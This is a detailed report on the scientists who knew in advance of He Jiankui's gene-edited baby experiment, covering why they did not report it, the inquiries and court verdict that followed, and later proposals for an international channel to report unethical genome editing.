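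All these stakes were small, and none of the volunteers had to accuse a colleague. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) describes the closest laboratory parallel, a bargaining game in which only some players know how much money there is to divide and can tell the others. In an earlier version of the study, Grimm, Choo and colleagues (2016) found that insiders who stood to gain by speaking up did not leave it to one another, but that the presence of other insiders sharply reduced whistleblowing when insiders had only altruistic reasons to speak up. The confidants had little to gain personally from reporting He Jiankui, so they were closer to the insiders with only altruistic reasons.

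### How often scientists report misconduct

*Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Wells, 2006) presents a Gallup survey for the US Office of Research Integrity, the federal body that oversees misconduct cases in government-funded health research. Of 2,212 scientists with federal grants, 164 described 201 incidents of suspected fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in their own departments over three years. Someone had reported 58 percent of the incidents to the institution, and the respondents themselves had reported 24 percent.

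That is far above the 5 percent in the opening calculation, but the scientists in the survey were describing their own departments and most of them knew whom to tell, both of which would make reporting more likely. Among those who knew, 30 percent of incidents went unreported, compared with 68 percent among the 22 who did not. Some of that gap may exist because people learn where reports go by reporting something.

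Reviewers excluded 64 further incidents because they fell outside the federal definition of misconduct, including nine about ethics review or the treatment of research subjects. They would probably have excluded a report from He Jiankui's confidants too, because the confidants knew of a dangerous experiment with a claimed approval but had no evidence of faked data.

*On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Horbach, Breit and colleagues, 2020) analysed written answers from 194 researchers at eight European universities. Professors had reported 67 percent of the cases they witnessed, doctoral students and teaching assistants 39 percent, and postdocs 35 percent. Junior researchers often feared for their careers, and some did not know where to report misconduct. Witnesses reported fabrication more often than authorship disputes (11 of 13 cases, compared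 with 16 of 49). The sample is small, and Horbach and colleagues do not claim that the proportions hold elsewhere.

Uncertainty about whether the plan was misconduct fits the He Jiankui case better than fear of a superior does. The National Academies' conditional wording could make the plan look like a matter of judgment. Quake, Mello and Porteus were established professors, and He Jiankui had no power over them.

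### He Jiankui chose whom to tell

He Jiankui chose his confidants and kept deciding who would hear more, but the calculations so far treat them as a random sample. In a hypothetical group of sixty scientists, thirty each have a 10 percent chance of reporting a trial they know about, and the other thirty would never report one. The average is still 5 percent. The chance of a report is about 96 percent if all sixty know, but zero if only the second thirty know.

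To report the work, someone had to know about it and be willing to object. He Jiankui tended to keep the people most ready to object from learning what he was doing, so their information was often old or false. Jaenisch and Porteus, two of his harshest critics, seem to have heard nothing of the pregnancy that spring, and Hurlbut never learned that a trial was running.

DeWitt, Mello and, if the second-hand accounts are right, Pei all knew of the trial or the pregnancy and objected. Selection cannot explain why these three did not tell any authority, if they did not.

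### What one case can support

Nobody knows how many people were in a position to report, and it is unclear who belongs on Ferrell's list. Cohen places George Church outside the circle, although the Associated Press had shown Church the manuscripts before it published. Cohen includes Yu Jun because Yu sat in on the first consent meeting. Yu told Cohen that he had been chatting with Deem about something else and did not know that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos. "If it's not my business, I pay very little attention," Yu said. Reporters have named only about fifteen people said to have heard of the plan or the pregnancy before the births, and some of them dispute it.

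The number matters a great deal. The table gives the chance that nobody reports when people decide independently.

| People who knew enough to report | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% |

If sixty well-informed people each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting, their silence would be surprising enough to need an explanation. Silence would be about 17 times more likely in the shared-belief example, where it had an 80 percent chance. With ten such people, it would be only slightly more likely in that example than under independence, and ordinary reluctance would be enough to explain what happened. A single case of silence cannot show which explanation is right.

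The interviews and emails are more useful than the count. Several confidants said they had nowhere to report their concerns, which is direct evidence for one shared cause. There is weaker evidence that the claimed approval was another. Quake said he had relied on it, but Porteus was angry when he heard of it, and he took no further action because he assumed he had dissuaded He Jiankui. Selection also has good support, since He Jiankui told different people different things. The volunteer's dilemma has the least support because it requires people to expect others to act, and most of the confidants did not know of any others.

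None of this shows how often groups of scientists keep such secrets. People study this case because the babies were born. If a colleague's private phone call had stopped a similar plan elsewhere, there might be no public record of it to compare with this case.

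## What Stanford, Rice and the Chinese authorities found

After the births became public, Stanford University, Rice University and the government of Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, opened inquiries into who had taken part in the experiment. None has published a view on whether people who only knew about it should have told someone.

### Stanford's review

Stanford reviewed the conduct of Quake, Porteus and William Hurlbut, but accounts differ on what prompted the review. The New York Times traced it to letters from the president of the Southern University of Science and Technology, He Jiankui's employer. Cohen quotes the letters, in which the president accused Quake of giving instructions for "the preparation and implementation of the experiment", as well as for the papers, the publicity and the response to criticism. MIT Technology Review, in a report that the Genetic Literacy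 Project excerpted as *Stanford investigating whether faculty has ties to controversial Chinese CRISPR baby experiment* (2019), said instead that Stanford had acted on press reports that three of its faculty had known of the plan, more than at any other institution. Both explanations may be right. A Stanford spokesperson, EJ Miranda, confirmed the review in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to investigate faculty members' ties with Chinese scientist amid gene-editing controversy* (2019), but said only that the university routinely looks into "concerns that are brought to our attention".

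The president had a stake in the accusation, because the university had employed He Jiankui and denied knowing about the project. Its biologists had condemned the work within two days of the news, in the *Joint Statement of All Faculty Members of the Department of Biology* (2018). Cohen reads the letters as an attempt to shift the blame. The accusation about publicity had some basis, since Quake had advised He Jiankui on when to announce the births and whom to brief first. The claim that Quake had directed the experiment was far more serious, and nobody has published evidence for it.

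People familiar with Stanford's review told MIT Technology Review that its purpose was to establish what "liabilities or risks" the university might have. That probably explains why it focused on participation. A university may be held responsible if a professor helps run an unapproved trial on people, but it faces much less risk if the professor only hears about someone else's trial.

A Stanford faculty member and an outside investigator carried out the review, which took about two months according to The Stanford Daily. The university named neither of them. It announced the result on 16 April 2019, just after The New York Times published its interview with Quake.

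In its short statement, Stanford University said the reviewers had found that its researchers did not participate in the embryo editing and had "no research, financial or organizational ties" to it. The researchers had expressed "serious concerns" to He Jiankui. When he went ahead anyway, they had urged him to identify an unmet medical need, obtain informed consent and IRB approval, and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. He Jiankui had told them he had the approvals.

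Stanford did not name the three men in the statement either, so it is hard to tell which finding applies to whom. "Serious concerns" is a mild description of what Porteus says he told He Jiankui. The advice about proper practice closely matches what Quake remembers saying. By their own accounts, Porteus and Hurlbut did not know that He Jiankui had gone ahead, so they could not have given him that advice in response. The statement's order of events does not quite fit Quake's account either, since he recalls objecting and giving the advice in the same conversation in August 2016, before there was a trial.

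Stanford was more specific in a letter to Quake, which The New York Times obtained and quoted in *Stanford Clears Professor of Helping With Gene-Edited Babies Experiment*, an article carried by Pulse Uganda. After weighing "evidence and witness statements", the reviewers concluded that Quake "observed proper scientific protocol" and had not directly participated in the work in any way, including its conception. They also accepted that he had discouraged He Jiankui from pursuing it. Quake said the conclusion was consistent with "what I knew to be true".

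### Quake's emails and He Jiankui's notes

The published emails confirm that Quake pressed for ethics approval and peer review. But in them he never told He Jiankui to stop, and he congratulated him on the pregnancy. The finding that Quake discouraged the plan must therefore rest on what he or other witnesses told the reviewers, or on documents that Stanford has not released. Quake chose which emails to show the newspaper, so the reviewers may have seen more of them.

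The other person at the August 2016 meeting was He Jiankui, and there is no sign that the reviewers heard from him. None of the people in his circle who spoke to Cohen reported direct contact with him after 21 January 2019, which was before Stanford confirmed the review.

In 2023 *The New Yorker* published extracts from "Stephen Quake advice", He Jiankui's own record of the relationship. Some of it supports Stanford's conclusion. According to *The Transformative, Alarming Power of Gene Editing*, He Jiankui wrote that Quake had told him to document everything so that nobody could suspect fraud, and had said "you must address the ethics".

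The passage in which Quake suggests how to win over the second hospital's director is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because the twins had already been born. If Quake said this, he was suggesting how to get an approval that should have come before anyone treated a patient, and few ethics committees would consider that proper protocol.

Quake denies coaching He Jiankui in this way, and the notes may be unreliable because He Jiankui wrote them for himself and liked to suggest that famous scientists supported him. No one has said whether the reviewers saw the notes. Even if the notes are accurate, they describe advice given after the births, so they would weaken the finding about Quake's conduct much more than the finding that he took no part in creating the twins.

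Stanford has not published the review, a list of the evidence or the names of the witnesses. Cohen noted that the university had cleared all three men without releasing any details. Outsiders can't check how the reviewers weighed Quake's memory against his emails, or whether they asked Porteus why he had not followed up.

Stanford also did not say whether any of the three should have alerted someone. Its statement ended with a promise to help develop "shared professional guidelines" for genetic technology. Greely's wish that each had "done something more" addressed a question the university had not. The following January, in The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as 'CRISPR Baby' scientist sentenced to three years*, Christopher Scott, a medical ethicist at Baylor College of Medicine, was still asking what duty people have to report such an intention or experiment when they know of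 it directly.

### Massachusetts and Berkeley

Mello worked at the University of Massachusetts and DeWitt at the University of California, Berkeley, but no review by either university is publicly known.

A representative of Mello's university defended him, telling the Associated Press that faculty members may sit on scientific advisory boards. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a research charity that pays Mello, had told He Jiankui in a lawyer's email that Mello did not represent it at Direct Genomics. Both statements concern whether Mello could hold the position and don't address what he discussed with He Jiankui while he held it.

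On 22 November 2018, three days before the news broke, He Jiankui emailed Mello to thank him for suggestions about a syndrome called HEU, which affects many uninfected children of mothers with HIV and makes them more susceptible to childhood illnesses. One paragraph of the email proposed gene editing as a "novel strategy" against HEU, and the same paragraph appears in the conclusion of the manuscript on the twins. MIT Technology Review, which published the exchange, found no evidence for the idea. He Jiankui also assured Mello, "Again, I won't tell people you know what is happening here."

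Mello says through a spokesman that he never advised He Jiankui on how to write the paper. This could be true even if the email is accurate, because Mello might have mentioned HEU in a general conversation about HIV and children. But seven months earlier, Mello had asked not to be kept informed. A university review could have established what Mello suggested and whether he knew what it was for.

DeWitt's case raises a smaller version of the same problem. He Jiankui's manuscript credits DeWitt with helping to edit it, but DeWitt remembers giving only general feedback. Editing the paper would have involved him more than hearing about the experiment, though less than working on it. As far as is known, Berkeley has never said publicly whether DeWitt helped edit the manuscript.

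### Michael Deem at the consent meetings

The strongest evidence that an American took part in the research concerns Michael Deem, a professor of bioengineering and physics at Rice. Deem supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, introduced him to Quake and later shared a laboratory with him in Shenzhen. The two had co-authored eight papers by 2017, none about gene editing. *Who is He Jiankui's mentor Michael Deem* (2018), a post on the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler's blog, quotes the Associated Press report announcing the births, which described Deem as the American who "worked with him on this project".

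A member of He Jiankui's laboratory filmed part of the first consent meeting, on 10 June 2017. Cohen saw the recording, and a still from it shows Deem and Yu Jun sitting across the table from He Jiankui and the couples. Deem told the Associated Press, "I met the parents. I was there for the informed consent of the parents." Deem also said he "absolutely" believed the parents could understand the risks.

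Jane Qiu wrote about Deem's role for STAT in January 2019, in an article reprinted by GMWatch as *American scientist played more active role in "CRISPR babies" project* (2019). An unnamed Chinese member of the team told her that Deem had joined meetings with several volunteers in 2017 and had helped to obtain their consent through a translator. If so, he took part in the trial, because obtaining consent is part of running one. Jia Ping, a human rights lawyer in Beijing, thought the presence of a prominent American professor would have helped persuade people to join. The volunteers would not have known that neither Deem nor He Jiankui had any experience of clinical trials.

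Deem's lawyers, David Gerger and Matt Hennessy, deny much of this. In December 2018 they said he "did not do human research on this project". The next month they said he was not in China when the twins' parents gave consent and had not otherwise taken part. The Associated Press told Qiu that it had quoted Deem accurately and stood by its story. By the summer of 2019 the lawyers had gone further, telling Cohen that Deem "did not meet the parents of the reported CCR5-edited children", or anybody else whose embryos were edited.

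The earlier denials could be consistent with the film. The twins' parents may not have been at the June meeting, and Deem may have used "the parents" to mean couples who hoped to become parents. The Associated Press wrote that Deem was in China when "potential participants" gave their consent.

The last denial is harder to reconcile. Eight couples enrolled in the trial, including the two at the meeting with Deem. *The New Yorker* reports that six women received edited embryos, so at most two couples had no embryos edited. The lawyers would be right if those were the two couples at the meeting. If couples had attended at random, the chance of that would be 1 in 28, because there are 28 ways to pick two couples from eight. The lawyers could also be right if, for example, the figure of six women is wrong or they don't count sitting in on a meeting as meeting someone.

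### Yu Jun

Yu Jun, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Beijing Institute of Genomics, sat beside Deem at the consent meeting. He says he was chatting with Deem and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos.

It would be surprising for a geneticist to have missed this. One of the consent forms described a technique that might produce "an IVF baby naturally immunized against AIDS", and Yu, unlike Deem, presumably did not need a translator. But the film covers only part of the meeting, and nobody has reported that Yu spoke to the couples, appeared on a manuscript or received data. There is far less evidence of participation by Yu than by Deem, and the dispute is mainly about whether Yu understood what he was watching.

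If, as Yu says, the two men were chatting about other things, Deem was hardly helping to obtain consent at that meeting, but he also had little basis for telling the Associated Press that the couples understood the risks.

### The manuscripts and the trial data

Qiu found that He Jiankui had listed Deem as an author of three manuscripts. The first described the twins' birth and had ten authors. An early draft put He Jiankui last and Deem just before him. In the version that went to Nature in November 2018, He Jiankui came first and Deem last, the place biologists usually give to the senior scientist who oversaw a study. The second manuscript, which also went to Nature, covered editing CCR5 in mice, monkeys and human embryos. The third covered editing PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol, and went to Science Translational Medicine. Notes on the authors' contributions in the second and third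 manuscripts credited Deem with designing the project and with writing and editing the manuscript.

The copy of the twins manuscript that reached MIT Technology Review had no such note, so it is unclear what the team claimed Deem had done in the trial itself.

The lawyers first told Qiu that Deem was not "the lead, last, or corresponding author" of any such paper and had not authorised anyone to submit one. After she asked again, they acknowledged that he was listed on all three and said he had told the journals to remove his name. They also said that he "has not designed, carried out, or executed" any studies of CRISPR gene editing, which contradicts the contribution notes. They did not answer when she asked whether Deem denied any involvement.

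Greely considered the authorship strong evidence that Deem had taken a significant part. It is certainly evidence that He Jiankui wanted editors to believe so, but he liked to use other people's reputations, and a professor at a well-known American university would have been a valuable last author. The timing of Deem's request to the journals could help settle this, but nobody has published the dates. Both journals automatically email every listed author when a paper arrives, so a scientist listed without permission would probably object at once, while one who had agreed might object only after the scandal.

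In *The mystery surrounding the U.S. scientist in the 'CRISPR babies' scandal*, published by STAT in March 2022, Molteni (2022) wrote that Deem might have been more extensively involved than previously reported. According to Williams's summary, the main new claim was that Deem regularly received data while the trial was running, which Deem denies. Receiving data would not by itself make him a participant, since He Jiankui also walked Quake through his results, though only after the birth. Receiving it regularly during the trial would be stronger evidence of participation, because people who regularly get a trial's data are usually helping to run it.

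Deem probably participated, but the evidence does not prove it. The film and his own words place him at a consent meeting, and his lawyers concede that his name was on the papers. The claims that he actively did research come from unnamed sources and documents that He Jiankui's team prepared.

Knoepfler told Qiu that he doubted He Jiankui would have gone ahead if Deem had strongly disapproved. That is speculative, since disapproval from Porteus and others did not stop He Jiankui. But Deem was his former supervisor and closest American collaborator, and nobody has reported that Deem objected. Deem could also have consulted Kirstin Matthews, a researcher in biomedical ethics at Rice who had recently written a paper on flu with him. She said she would have recommended extreme caution if he had told her about the project, according to CNN's *Rice professor under investigation for role in 'world's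 first gene-edited babies'*.

### Rice's unpublished investigation

Rice announced a "full investigation" of Deem's involvement in November 2018, after the Associated Press quoted him. It said it had not known about the experiment and did not believe any of the clinical work had taken place in the United States. It condemned the experiment before the investigation had finished, saying the work violated scientific conduct guidelines wherever it was done.

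For Rice, whether Deem, its professor, had participated mattered more than whether he had known. Qiu reported that US rules require researchers to get approval from their home ethics committee before running a clinical trial abroad, even without federal money, and that Deem had not obtained approval from Rice. Kiran Musunuru told her that a breach of the rules protecting human subjects would be "career suicide". Deem's laboratory had at least two federal grants, one from the National Science Foundation and one from the Department of Energy. It is unknown whether he used either for the embryo project, and his lawyers would not say.

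Deem's career suffered before Rice reached any public conclusion. A professor at the City University of Hong Kong told Qiu that the university had offered Deem the post of dean of engineering in 2018, and he was due to start in early January 2019. The university instead appointed an acting dean and made Deem's contract depend on what Rice found.

In April 2019, when Stanford cleared its three researchers, a Rice spokesman told the Associated Press (2019) that the university was still investigating. Rice said the same to MIT Technology Review that December. In January 2020, its public affairs office declined to comment to the student newspaper. Deem left Rice in the summer of 2020. As of December 2026, Rice does not appear to have published any finding about him, though the last detailed news report on the matter is Molteni's, from 2022.

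Deem's departure from Rice proves little, because the university has not said publicly whether he resigned, whether it asked him to leave, or whether the investigation played any part. This silence leaves everyone worse off, including Deem, who has had no published finding that he could respond to or that could clear him.

### The Guangdong inquiry

A team from Guangdong province published preliminary findings on 21 January 2019, less than two months after the news broke. Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reported that He Jiankui had raised money and assembled researchers on his own, "intentionally dodged supervision" and recruited the couples with a fake ethics certificate. Because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, he had other people take the volunteers' blood tests. Of the eight couples, two conceived, five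 did not and one dropped out. The state would monitor the health of the twins and of the woman who was still pregnant.

The university in Shenzhen ended his contract the same day. It had earlier said it wanted international experts to investigate independently and publish the results, but Cohen found no such inquiry had taken place. Cohen also pointed out that the provincial team released no documents and did not name its members.

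The fake certificate is the most contentious of these findings. HarMoniCare had said it suspected that someone had forged the signatures on its approval. Ferrell told *The New Yorker* that it was "deceptive" to put the blame there, because in his view the real fraud was the Guangzhou hospital's backdated form. The National Health Commission wrote in *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) that He Jiankui forged the papers "through other parties", which implies that he had help, but it did not say from whom.

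The disagreement over the certificate affects how one judges the scientists He Jiankui confided in. If he forged it, he deceived Quake and Porteus about the one safeguard both mentioned. If committee members did sign it, the safeguard existed but failed. In either case, the approval had no legal force.

The investigators wrote that the project team included "some overseas members" but did not name them. Qiu noted that Deem was the only foreign scientist known to have been involved. The investigators promised punishment for "other relevant personnel and organizations", and the health commission referred to people and institutes "involved in the experiment". The published findings do not cover people who had only heard about the experiment. They also do not mention any officials, although Xie Bingwen had supported He Jiankui from early on, if Ferrell's account is correct.

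The claim that He Jiankui had evaded supervision was also convenient for those responsible for supervising him. Chen Bingzhong, a former director of the China Institute of Health Education, did not accept that He Jiankui had acted without support. Chen argued in Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers* that He Jiankui's university had long known what he was doing and that someone should be held accountable. Chen gave no evidence that the university knew, and it denies having known.

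### The verdict

On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice. All three pleaded guilty. The judges heard the case in private to protect the families, so the public knows their reasoning only from official summaries.

According to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), the court found that He Jiankui had learned that embryo editing could make money and began applying it to assisted reproduction in 2016. The three men knew they were violating regulations and medical ethics, and went ahead without establishing that the method was safe or effective. None of them was qualified to practise medicine. The court agreed with the investigators that He Jiankui had forged the ethics documents.

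| Defendant | Part in the experiment | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Led the project | Three years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | Injected the embryos, according to the manuscript | Two years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | Embryologist, named as the applicant in the trial registry | 18 months, suspended for two years | 500,000 yuan |

Sixth Tone's *Chinese Gene-Editing Scientist He Jiankui Jailed for 3 Years* reports that Zhang worked at the reproductive centre of Guangdong General Hospital and Qin at a Shenzhen University hospital. But a Nature report, reprinted by Scientific American as *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*, describes Qin as an embryologist at He Jiankui's university. The health ministry banned all three for life from working in reproductive medicine, and the science ministry barred them from applying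 for research funds.

The doctors who transferred the embryos were not among the defendants. The official account calls them "unwitting" and says the three men deceived them. This is plausible. Jeanne O'Brien, a fertility doctor who read the manuscript for MIT Technology Review, explained that IVF follows the same steps and timetable whether or not someone edits the embryos. He Jiankui needed only one willing embryologist. *The New Yorker* mentions a "compliant doctor" at the Guangzhou hospital, so at least one may have known more. If the court was right about the others, scientists in California and Massachusetts knew more about the pregnancy than doctors who treated the patients.

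The charge of illegal medical practice could not have applied to people who had merely heard of the plan, whatever the judges thought of their silence, because they had practised no medicine. Two Chinese bioethicists, Lei Ruipeng and Qiu Renzong, called it "ridiculous" that the scandal had been reduced to this charge, in a commentary quoted in Biopolitical Times' *Reactions to Jail Sentences for "CRISPR Babies" Scientists, and What Comes Next*. *China Focus* (2019), the state agency Xinhua's English report on the verdict, does not mention confidants.

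Nature reported just after the verdict that only the three defendants had faced penalties. The twins manuscript had ten authors, including Deem and Bai Hua, the head of the AIDS support network that helped find the couples. Benjamin Hurlbut told The Washington Post that punishing He Jiankui should not distract from examining the "supporting roles" others had played, particularly in the international scientific community.

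## Plans for a place to report, 2019 to 2026

A Shenzhen court punished three of the people who ran the trial, but none of the inquiries created a place where anyone could report another such trial. Such a place would have helped Porteus, who did not know where to go, but it would not have corrected his mistaken belief that he had talked He Jiankui out of the plan. Scientists, lawyers and ethicists proposed several reporting channels in the years after the births, but none appears to have opened by late 2026.

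### A different culture, or a duty to report

Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, noted that the confidants had pointed most consistently to "the absence of a global oversight body", but she wanted a more compassionate scientific culture as the remedy. Such a culture might have changed what Mello did, since he knew what was wrong with the experiment and asked not to hear more about it. But scientists with urgent concerns still need to know whom to contact, because cultures change slowly.

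In an editorial in Science, the presidents of three national academies wanted "an international mechanism" for raising concerns about research that broke accepted standards. Greely quotes the editorial and goes further, writing that he is "largely convinced" scientists should have an obligation to report. He sketches a system in which they would report some kinds of illegal, unethical or dangerous research to "scientific snitching" bodies, which universities, funders, governments or an international organisation could run. The law could shield anyone who reported in good faith from lawsuits.

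Greely drew on existing duties to report. Doctors must report suspected child abuse and colleagues who practise while impaired, and failing to report abuse is sometimes a crime. He also mentioned American *qui tam* laws, which give whistleblowers a share of the money from successful fraud suits, though a secret embryo trial would rarely produce money to share. He was unsure of the details and asked the National Academies, or a similar group, to study whether such a duty was feasible.

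### Two proposals in 2020

*Germline genome modification through novel political, ethical, and social lenses* points out that many research institutions already had whistleblowing policies. Chen and colleagues explain that these policies were of little use to He Jiankui's confidants. Whistleblowers almost always raise a concern inside their own organisation first, usually more than once, before they go to a regulator or the press, but most of the confidants worked for other employers in another country.

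In *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (2020), Schaefer, Labude and colleagues proposed an international body to fill that gap, arguing that scientists have a responsibility to protect the trustworthiness of science. Three of them later worked with Chen and colleagues, who added that the lack of a channel may lead scientists to believe, wrongly, that their field would rather tolerate bad conduct than face disruption. Chen and colleagues claimed only that a channel would partly solve the practical problem, and they also wanted scientists to challenge the norm of silence.

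The International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing published a more detailed plan that September in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (National Academies, 2020). The US academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society had convened the commission, which was separate from the committee behind the 2017 report.

Anyone could report a concern about work in any country, including countries with no rules on germline editing. Reports would go to a single "highly visible, easily discoverable entity". That entity would keep the reporter anonymous, because complaining can damage a person's career, and would tell the regulator in the country concerned, which would investigate. Nobody would publish the details before the investigation, to protect people and businesses from false accusations. The commission also formally recommended that the mechanism eventually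 disclose concerns publicly.

The commission knew of no exact precedent but pointed to the World Anti-Doping Agency, which lets anyone report a suspected doping violation. Sports organisations around the world have signed a common anti-doping code with penalties, but the new entity would have no such code to rely on. The nearest equivalent for embryos is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which prohibits heritable editing, but neither China nor the United States is a party to it.

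### The World Health Organization's plan

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee in December 2018. Its 18 members included Robin Lovell-Badge, one of the Hong Kong organisers, and Alta Charo, who had said it was unclear how anyone would have raised concerns. The committee commissioned a study of whistleblowing and published its advice in July 2021 as *Human Genome Editing: recommendations*.

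The committee wanted a confidential channel for concerns about "possibly illegal, unregistered, unethical and unsafe" genome editing. That scope is much broader than the US definition of research misconduct. WHO would receive the reports, at least at first, and pass each one to the body best placed to investigate or punish, such as a national regulator, ministry, academy, journal, professional society or funder. The investigation would follow a transparent process, and whoever raised the concern would get support and protection. The committee also worried that "whistleblowing" had become pejorative and suggested "speaking up" instead.

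The committee left most of the channel's design to a collaboration that it asked WHO's Science Division to lead. It warned that there was little interest in new mechanisms, partly because resources were lacking. UN News' *UN reports ‘leap forward’ in regulating DNA-altering technology to benefit all* (2021) reported that WHO would gather participants to develop the channel.

### A proposal in 2024, and what exists now

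Three years later, the reporting channel was still only a proposal. For *Governing with public engagement* (2024), Barlevy, Juengst and colleagues interviewed thirty experts, held four public forums with 150 Americans in total, and then worked out recommendations with some of the experts. Charo was again a co-author.

Like the WHO committee, they favoured a hand-off, in which an international body such as WHO would receive anonymous "expressions of concern" and pass those that met a threshold to national bodies with the power to investigate. In an alternative they described, major research funders would jointly create a global version of the US Office of Research Integrity. Institutions funded for genome-editing research on patients would have "mandatory reporters", and the rules would list the actions that triggered a report. Their example was germline editing with the intent to implant,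 which is what Porteus heard about in his office.

Some people connected to the He Jiankui scandal had suggested giving the FBI a role. Barlevy and colleagues rejected the idea because the FBI deals with crimes, and some irresponsible research breaks no criminal law.

| Plan | Who may report | First recipient | Who investigates | Protection for the reporter | Protection for the accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
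| Greely, 2019 | Scientists, as a duty | A new body, host undecided | Undecided | Immunity from lawsuits for good-faith reports | Screening by the new body |
| International Commission, 2020 | Anyone | One international entity | The national regulator | Anonymity | No publicity before an investigation |
| WHO committee, 2021 | Anyone with a concern | WHO, at least at first | The most suitable regulator, ministry, academy, journal, society or funder | Confidentiality and support | A transparent process |
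| Barlevy and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly scientists | WHO or a similar body | National bodies | Anonymity, with safeguards against retaliation still to be designed | A threshold for passing cases on |

In May 2026 WHO's web page on human genome editing listed what the committee's work had produced: the recommendations, a governance framework, a registry of clinical trials, a policy statement and reports of meetings. It did not list a reporting channel. It also did not mention a review of progress on the recommendations, which the committee had asked WHO to start by July 2024. This is only weak evidence that WHO had not acted, because it could have begun work without announcing it. But a scientist looking for somewhere to report would probably start with that page, so a channel not listed there would not be easy to find, as the commission said it should be. No report to any such body has come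 to light.

A scientist who learned of a secret trial today would therefore have roughly the options that Kofler listed in 2019, though much would depend on the country. In Britain, an obvious place to report concerns is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses embryo research and can suspend or revoke a licence.

### The 2018 case, step by step

Together, the WHO committee's hand-off and the commission's rules on secrecy are specific enough to test on He Jiankui's case, by supposing that the reporting channel had existed in February 2018.

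Porteus could have reported that He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had told him in person that he had ethics committee approval to create pregnancies with edited embryos and was about to start. Porteus could have attached the email requesting the meeting and said that a graduate student was present. He could also have added, from the talks at Berkeley and Cold Spring Harbor, that the target was probably CCR5. Porteus had no copy of the approval and did not know that the first transfer had already failed, so his report would have described a future trial.

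WHO could have checked whether He Jiankui's trial was registered without contacting anyone. It runs a platform that collects entries from national trial registries, and the trial was in none of them until November. Researchers are supposed to register a trial before they enrol anyone, so the missing entry would have justified some questions, though it would not have shown whether the approval was real.

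The report would have been far stronger if Quake had sent his document about the hospital's approval to the same address, and DeWitt had sent his email about enrolling patients there too. This is the best argument for a single recipient, because perhaps no one would have seen both reports if one had gone to a dean at Stanford and the other to a dean at Berkeley.

WHO would then have written to China's health ministry, whose norms banned the experiment. The timing was poor because the government was reorganising the ministry, which it replaced with the National Health Commission in March. Officials in Beijing would probably have passed the letter to Guangdong province, which might have passed it to Shenzhen.

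The complaint could easily have stalled there. Chen and colleagues write that after a student died following an experimental cancer treatment in 2016, the national authorities suspended unapproved uses of high-risk treatments and made hospitals responsible for managing such technologies. A local official could therefore have thought it right to leave the complaint to the hospital. HarMoniCare might have disowned the approval, as it later did. But an inspector who visited HarMoniCare might have found no patients, since, according to Ferrell, the team carried out the procedures in Guangzhou.

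Officials might also have been reluctant to act. He Jiankui had generous state funding, and the state broadcaster had featured him in a 2017 series on Chinese scientific achievements. When the births became public, the People's Daily website celebrated "a historical breakthrough", then deleted the article once the condemnation began. An official who received a letter in March 2018 would have had no public outcry to react to. If Ferrell is right about Xie Bingwen, at least one official in Shenzhen already supported the project.

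The twins' embryos were transferred in late March, at most eight weeks after Porteus's meeting. A determined ministry could have stopped the trial in that time, but a report from Porteus alone would probably have moved too slowly to prevent the twins' birth. The report would still have been on file in April, when Quake and Mello received the email announcing the pregnancy. If either had forwarded that email to WHO, it would have had written confirmation of the earlier warning more than six months before the third child's mother became pregnant. The channel's most plausible benefit would have been preventing that pregnancy, and even this would have required Quake or Mello to use it.

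Porteus might not have stayed anonymous. He Jiankui told different people different things, so a complaint saying he was about to start would have pointed to Porteus, who had just berated him. WHO could have reduced this risk by passing on only the allegation and the laboratory's name, but investigators would then have had less information.

### False reports and scientists who still say nothing

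Barlevy and colleagues shared Greely's worry about malicious reports. They feared "vigilantism", and also that the formal process needed to prevent it would become cumbersome. The commission proposed keeping complaints private until a regulator had looked into them. This would protect a researcher's public reputation, but an innocent researcher would still face an investigation.

If a report is anonymous, nobody can ask the sender a follow-up question or find out whether the sender is a competitor. In a confidential channel, the people who run it know the sender's name and hide it from everyone else. WHO could then have asked Porteus exactly what He Jiankui had said about the approval. Confidentiality seems better for a secret trial, where the first report is likely to be incomplete, provided the reporter trusts the people who keep the name.

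Some scientists would use neither. Barlevy and colleagues list fear for one's reputation among the drawbacks of any formal system, and note that doctors are often unwilling to testify against each other in malpractice cases. Knowing where to report probably helps, as the American survey of misconduct suggested, but the WHO committee accepted that having a place to report was not enough and called for a change in the culture around reporting, much as Kofler had.

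### Would anyone still confide?

A duty to report might also stop people from telling colleagues anything that could get them reported. If He Jiankui had known that Porteus would have to pass on what he heard, He would probably not have gone to see him, and Porteus could then not have argued with him or reported him. Greely compares this to the problem faced by paediatricians, who often lose a family as patients after reporting suspected abuse. He also warns that destroying confidentiality in science could slow scientific progress.

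How much this matters depends on how many people would stop talking and how many of the remaining listeners would report. If a scientist tells ten colleagues, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting him, the chance of at least one report is about 10 percent. If a duty to report makes him tell only three, but each of them has a 30 percent chance of reporting him, the chance rises to about 66 percent. The duty would lower the chance of a report only if he told almost nobody.

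He Jiankui would have found it difficult to keep the plan within his team, because he wanted advice, investors, publicity and the approval of famous scientists. A more disciplined person might have done so, and then only participants could have reported the plan.

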